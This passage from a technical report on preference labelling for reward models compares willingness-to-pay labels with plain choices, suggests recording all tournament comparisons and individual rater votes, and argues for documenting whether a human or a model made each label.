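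Whitfill and Slocum tested an alternative to plain choices between responses by asking five labellers how much they would pay to replace one response with another. They collected over 25,000 amounts, and labellers reported that each took roughly 6–10% longer than a plain choice. In one test, labellers said which of two models they preferred overall when the models differed on only three prompts. Training on the amounts favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on plain choices. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, training on the amounts matched the labellers' preference 92% of the time and training on plain choices 33%.

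Plain choices were therefore usually enough, and about half of their failures (32 of 67) came in cases where the two methods disagreed. The evidence from full-scale training is weaker. The two methods picked the preferred response 51.6% and 51.1% of the time, which is little better than chance. When each case was weighted by the stated payment, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. The payments were hypothetical, and people may state amounts they would not pay.

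### Recording more than the winner

The easiest improvement is to keep the comparisons the judge has already made, which requires only extra storage. A knockout among 16 candidates produces 15 comparisons, eight of them first-round pairs drawn without regard to quality. These include comparisons between middling responses, which best-of-N pairs leave out.

If the developer can afford new labels, the closest pairs may be the most informative. Zhao and Jun recommend labelling pairs for which the current reward model's estimate doesn't yet clearly favour either response, even if its estimate of the gap is less certain for other pairs. A wide margin of error does no harm when the whole range favours one response. West-of-N deliberately picks the easiest pairs, but its labels come from a model. A model that labels close pairs to train another will often pass on its mistakes, while people or an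 automatic checker can supply information that the reward model doesn't have.

Other additions recover specific things that a choice leaves out:

| Missing information | What to record | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Whether two responses are equally good | A tie option | Raters may overuse it on hard cases |
| Whether the winner is acceptable | A "neither" option or a pass mark | Standards vary between raters |
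| Which criterion decided | A separate choice for each criterion | About three times the labels for three criteria |
| How much better the winner is | A rating or an amount of money | Raters use scales differently |
| Whether people disagree | Every rater's choice | The cost rises with each rater |

With several raters, the individual votes give more information about preferences than the majority choice alone. Suppose 60% of people prefer one response to another. A majority of five raters will choose it 68% of the time, but all five will choose it only 8% of the time. If 90% of people prefer it, all five will choose it 59% of the time. If the developer stores only the majority choice, a near-even split looks the same as broad agreement. On contested questions, the record also doesn't show that a sizeable minority would have chosen the discarded response.

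Votes from several language models can't replace votes from several people, because disagreement among models doesn't measure disagreement among people. A dataset should therefore record who or what made each choice, including the version of any model and the instructions it received. Without this record, a later developer can't tell a human preference from GPT-4's rating or from a rule that always picks the larger model's response.
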